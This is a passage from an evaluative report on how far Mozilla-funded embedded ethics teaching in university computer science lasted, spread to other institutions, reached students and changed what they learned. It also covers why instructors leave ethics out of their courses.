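Northeastern has the strongest evidence of lasting change. The Mozilla Foundation reported that the university had made two permanent hires to keep delivering its modules, and Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*. The computer science and philosophy departments hired the two teachers jointly, and their work on modules counts in place of a standard course. The philosophy department and the college of engineering later jointly hired another philosopher. Basl and colleagues work on the Northeastern and Harvard programmes, so this is an insider's account, but permanent posts are easy to verify.

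Haverford changed more of its degree. Its computer science department rebuilt its data structures and algorithms teaching, extended the approach to the introductory courses and added a new required course. According to the Mozilla Foundation, other members of the department took over the team's materials, which is encouraging because teams had complained in 2019 about colleagues who needed convincing. At Brown, the project supported undergraduate teaching assistants in an effort covering 15 courses. Colby made its Computing Ethics course one of two required courses in a new AI concentration. This gives the subject a secure place, but in a separate course of the kind the funders had wanted to move away from.

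It is less clear whether the teaching lasted at Utah, which led the project with Haverford and Brown. The university's SCI Institute has since profiled the philosopher Thi Nguyen, who wants to bring a tailored version of embedded ethics to Utah. The team's algorithms assignments may still be in use there, but Nguyen's plan suggests that the grant did not produce a lasting university-wide programme.

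Mozilla paid for more work at some of the same universities. The Mozilla Foundation's wiki page *Mozilla Education* lists Northeastern, Buffalo and Berkeley among the 2023 grantees and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County among those for 2026. Continued activity at these four universities is therefore weak evidence that the teaching can survive without grants.

### Partners and other campuses

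Northeastern's team found internal money to expand to the university's campuses in the UK and California. The Mozilla Foundation's review is the only source for this, and it doesn't name any courses or give student numbers. Even if the expansion went as planned, it didn't bring the teaching to another institution.

Haverford's work also reached "related courses" at Bryn Mawr, a neighbouring college with close teaching ties to Haverford. The review doesn't name the courses or their instructors. An instructor there could ask the authors for help in person, so Bryn Mawr is a poor test of whether the materials work for instructors who don't know the authors.

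The evidence is better for Pan-Atlantic University in Nigeria. The Mozilla Foundation wrote in 2022 that the Colby and Bowdoin team's outreach included developing a course for the university. *Using Narratives to Teach Responsible Computing in the U.S. and Nigeria* (Doore, Ogunyemi and colleagues, 2025) is an experience report on the teaching in both countries. A conference profile (Researchr, *Omowumi Ogunyemi*) lists Ogunyemi at Pan-Atlantic, so this is one of the few claims that someone at the receiving institution has backed in print. However, Pan-Atlantic had the team's direct help, which an instructor who finds the narratives website would not have.

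### The universities that followed Harvard

The Mozilla Foundation's largest claim was that the University of Toronto, Stanford, Technion and Tufts, among others, had "adopted or studied" Embedded EthiCS. That phrase could cover anything from a full programme to a single meeting, so each university's involvement needs a separate check.

In the Harvard model, a philosopher and the course's professor pick an ethical problem that arises from the technical material, then build one or two class sessions and an assignment around it. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that began in spring 2017, when one doctoral student wrote modules for four courses. By spring 2018 the programme had covered 14 courses.

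The University of Toronto took up Harvard's model. When the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith proposed a programme there, she cited Harvard's as a precedent, according to the university's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate technology courses*. The initiative began in 2020 and reached 400 students in its first year. By 2023–24, enrolment in computer science courses with its modules was just under 5,000. On its page, the initiative thanks Barbara Grosz and Jeff Behrends of Harvard for their "inspiration and wisdom" and lists its funders, which do not include the Challenge.

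Stanford HAI's *Building an Ethical Computational Mindset* (2020) announced that Stanford was developing an Embedded EthiCS programme with the network of researchers behind Harvard's programme of the same name. A member of the institute's advisory board paid for Stanford's programme.

There is less evidence for the other two, Technion and Tufts. Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) lists Technion, in Israel, among the universities that Harvard helped to launch programmes. Technion itself provides little evidence beyond an article on embedded ethics by Ferdman and Ratti, one of whom works there. Tufts advertised a part-time post, starting in 2023, for someone to write ethics modules for existing computer science courses. The notice, Tufts University's *Visiting Scholar in Technology Ethics*, describes a plan similar to Harvard's but does not show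 that the programme went into operation.

It is hard to say how much the Challenge contributed to this adoption. Harvard had completed its pilot before the competition opened in October 2018. In January 2019, three months before the first grants, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reported that experts from more than 20 institutions had recently come to Harvard for a workshop. Basl and colleagues write that other programmes followed Harvard's through the Challenge, consultation with Harvard's team and independent initiatives. By their own accounts, Toronto and Stanford did so through consultation.

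The Challenge may still have helped, because Harvard held a Stage 1 grant when both programmes started and could have used some of it to pay for staff time spent advising others. A second grant could not have caused either launch if Mozilla paid it in 2021, as the tax return indicates. It could have supported later outreach, but other factors also contributed. Matthew Kopec, who directs Harvard's programme, told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT had convinced computer science faculty everywhere that students needed ethical reasoning. Harvard has since helped nine Hispanic-serving institutions pilot programmes focused on AI, with money from the National Science Foundation.

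These universities also copied a way of staffing courses, and hiring staff costs far more than downloading a module. Harvard runs modules in about 24 courses a year and has employed as many as four full-time philosophy postdocs, plus a permanent director. Stanford planned to hire three or four fellows for 2026–27, who would each spend half their time on the programme, according to a notice posted by the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics.

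### Instructors who found an exercise online

The clearest sign that people outside a team adopted its material comes from Colorado's *Black Mirror* writers' room exercise. *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (Smith, Payne and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier interview study of educators who had used the exercise. Many had chosen it because they found it online and could adapt it easily. The paper doesn't report the number of educators or where they taught, but those who found the exercise online were presumably outside the team. The Mozilla Foundation wrote that the Colorado team "iterated on" the exercise during the grant, so the Challenge may have improved an existing exercise.

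Apart from the work in Nigeria, no instructor outside the teams seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 about reusing Challenge materials. *Teaching Computer Science Ethics using Science Fiction* (2026) is such a study for other material. It describes five institutions that used lessons from one textbook, some for a whole semester and some for a single lecture. Instructors elsewhere may still be using the Challenge's modules, since someone who borrows an assignment for one week has little reason to write a paper about it.

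### How many students?

Mozilla's most prominent evidence of success is the number of students, but its totals do not agree.

| Date | Students | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | more than 15,000 | the whole first cohort |
| November 2022 | 20,000 | Berkeley alone |
| 2023 | over 50,000 | 100 courses at 19 institutions |
| Late 2026 | 26,385 | the first US cohort |

The first two figures come from the same review. The numbers it gives for Berkeley, Allegheny, Colby and Bowdoin, Georgetown and Santa Clara add up to about 22,000, which is more than 15,000 even without the other twelve teams. The 15,000 may cover only students in classes that the teams created, since Berkeley worked mainly in three very large existing courses. Alternatively, the foundation may have used an old total, or Berkeley may have counted enrolments, so that a student who took two of the courses appears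 twice.

The figure of 50,000 students is harder to explain. The Mozilla Foundation published it while introducing the judges for its second US competition, so it cannot include students from that round. Berkeley was adding about 7,000 students a year, which would not close the gap in a few months. Growth also cannot explain why the 2026 figure for the first cohort was about half as large. Mozilla may have removed double counting, changed its definition or corrected a mistake. The staff count also rose, from 60 faculty members in 2023 to 460 "faculty/staff" in 2026, perhaps because the later figure includes teaching assistants.

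Even the 2026 total looks odd, because subtracting the five teams' own figures leaves about 4,200 students for the other twelve teams. Harvard alone had enrolled about 2,750 by October 2020 (Harvard Gazette, 2020), although some of them enrolled before the grant.

These totals count students in the teams' courses, so they don't measure whether other institutions adopted the teaching. If the Berkeley figure is comparable with the 2026 total, Berkeley accounts for about three-quarters of it.

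### What students took from it

Enrolment is also a poor measure of learning, because a student counts the same whether the ethics takes up a few minutes or a whole term. Harvard's very large introductory course, CS50, has no room for full-group discussion, so its problem sets include short explanations and reflection questions. In one exercise on recovering data, students describe a case in which recovery might violate someone's privacy.

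Two accounts of how students reacted to Harvard's programme differ, and neither shows what students learned. In Grosz and colleagues' pilot surveys, more than 80 per cent of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. Lattman later wrote in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, an article in Harvard's student magazine, that few students took the programme seriously and many found it "funny-bad".

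Kopec and twelve co-authors found that Northeastern's modules had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes (*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, 2022). Those attitudes may not carry over into work, though. Letaw, Garcia and colleagues cite research in which students who were aware of ethical issues often failed to act on them (*Educating Educators to Integrate Inclusive Design Across a 4-Year CS Degree Program*, 2022).

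Colorado's team studied how students respond to a single assignment. *This Applies to the Real World* (Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler, 2023) describes the assignment, which is about Catter, a fictional social network for cats that dogs keep spamming. Students write a program that deletes every post containing the word "dog". The dogs then switch to slang such as "doggos", so students update the filter. Next, students use an off-the-shelf tool to remove posts that are negative about cats. They then watch a short talk on how keyword filters miss hateful speech, and write about the weaknesses of their own code.

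The researchers showed the assignment to 16 students in five focus groups. They left ethics out of the recruitment notices to avoid attracting only students who already cared about it. The groups quickly connected Catter to real platforms, and one student began to doubt the ready-made tools used in other courses. All but two students thought the talk and the written reflection belonged in a computer science class.

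The students' objections are useful to anyone planning to borrow the assignment. Some didn't want to write in a technical course, and others said they would see the reflection as a "grade bump". A few worried that instructors would push their own values. The students also talked mostly about platforms deleting harmless posts and rarely about harmful posts getting through. The researchers attributed this partly to the scenario they used. The study was small and took place at one mostly white university, and the students reviewed the assignment without completing it for a grade. It tested whether the design appealed to them but didn't measure what they learned.

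### Why instructors leave ethics out

Smith and colleagues, also at Colorado, surveyed 138 university computing instructors, nearly all in the United States. They recruited through social media and targeted emails that mentioned ethics, so instructors with no interest in ethics probably didn't respond. Each instructor answered questions about one course they taught.

Of those asked, 93 per cent agreed that students gain from discussing ethics in computing classes. But 51 per cent thought some computing topics have no ethical side, and 68 per cent said that including ethics takes a lot of an instructor's time. Two-thirds felt confident that they could teach it.

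Forty-two of the instructors left ethics out of the course they described. Their reasons fell into six groups:

- they preferred to leave it to another course or department
- technical topics had priority
- they saw no connection with their material
- they did not control the curriculum
- they lacked time, incentives or encouragement
- they thought ethics would distract students

One instructor who cared about ethics taught algorithms and could not think of an ethical issue that fitted the course. The Haverford, Utah and Brown team had written assignments for that subject, so better publicity might have helped this instructor. Publicity would not have helped another respondent, who had no say over the syllabus.

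Interviews by Colleen Greer and Marty Wolf of Bemidji's team suggest the same. Doore, Trim and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing*, report that the department chairs and faculty interviewed mentioned expertise, time and a lack of materials. Departments also deferred to accreditation bodies when explaining why they did not do more. Doore and colleagues also cite a survey of 500 US computer science degrees, which found that about half already required a dedicated course on technology and ethics, so instructors in those departments can reasonably say that someone else covers the subject.

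### Open materials and small grants

The Challenge's plan to publish materials openly addresses a need. Among instructors who taught ethics, 55 per cent told Smith and colleagues that online resources had helped them most, and about a third chose collaboration at their own institution. But these instructors had already decided to include the subject. They also found plenty of introductory material but much less for advanced courses.

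Doore and colleagues, who include members of the Challenge's teams and a Mozilla employee, explain why this gap is hard to fill. Single assignments and self-contained modules move between universities fairly easily because they depend little on the surrounding course. Modules closely integrated with a course are harder to move, except into standard introductory courses, because advanced electives vary so much. A discussion of racism that works at a historically Black university may also need a different approach where most students are white or from abroad.

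Assessment is also difficult for institutions that adopt the teaching. Doore and colleagues report that, in their experience, students who only have to submit code concentrate on the code and ignore the ethics. They therefore recommend adding short written reflections, which some of Colorado's students disliked. Jarzemsky and colleagues suggest a class discussion instead, which would also save grading time but needs an instructor who can lead it.

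Smith and colleagues found only one significant difference between instructors who included ethics and those who did not, which was whether they had a professional community in which to discuss it. The link was moderate (0.376 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1). Having a community may lead instructors to teach ethics, but those who already teach it also have more reason to look for a community. The finding still gives some support to Mozilla's meetings and its Community of Practice, which offered contact with other teachers as well as files to download.

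The grants were less well matched to the barriers. Nearly all the second-round money went to teams that were already convinced, and each grant might pay for one postdoc for about a year. Smith and colleagues suggested giving instructors extra pay, time off from other teaching or credit towards tenure. The Challenge could offer some of that to its own grantees, but not to instructors elsewhere who found a module online.

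Letaw and colleagues tried a more intensive approach with material from outside the Challenge. Over three months they taught 18 faculty members a method for finding features of software that exclude some users, then helped them fit it into their courses. Fifteen decided to change a course, and ten were teaching the new material that autumn. The study had no comparison group, so some faculty members might have made changes anyway. Bemidji's workshop offers similar help with rewriting assignments, but the university does not seem to have published how many institutions have run it.
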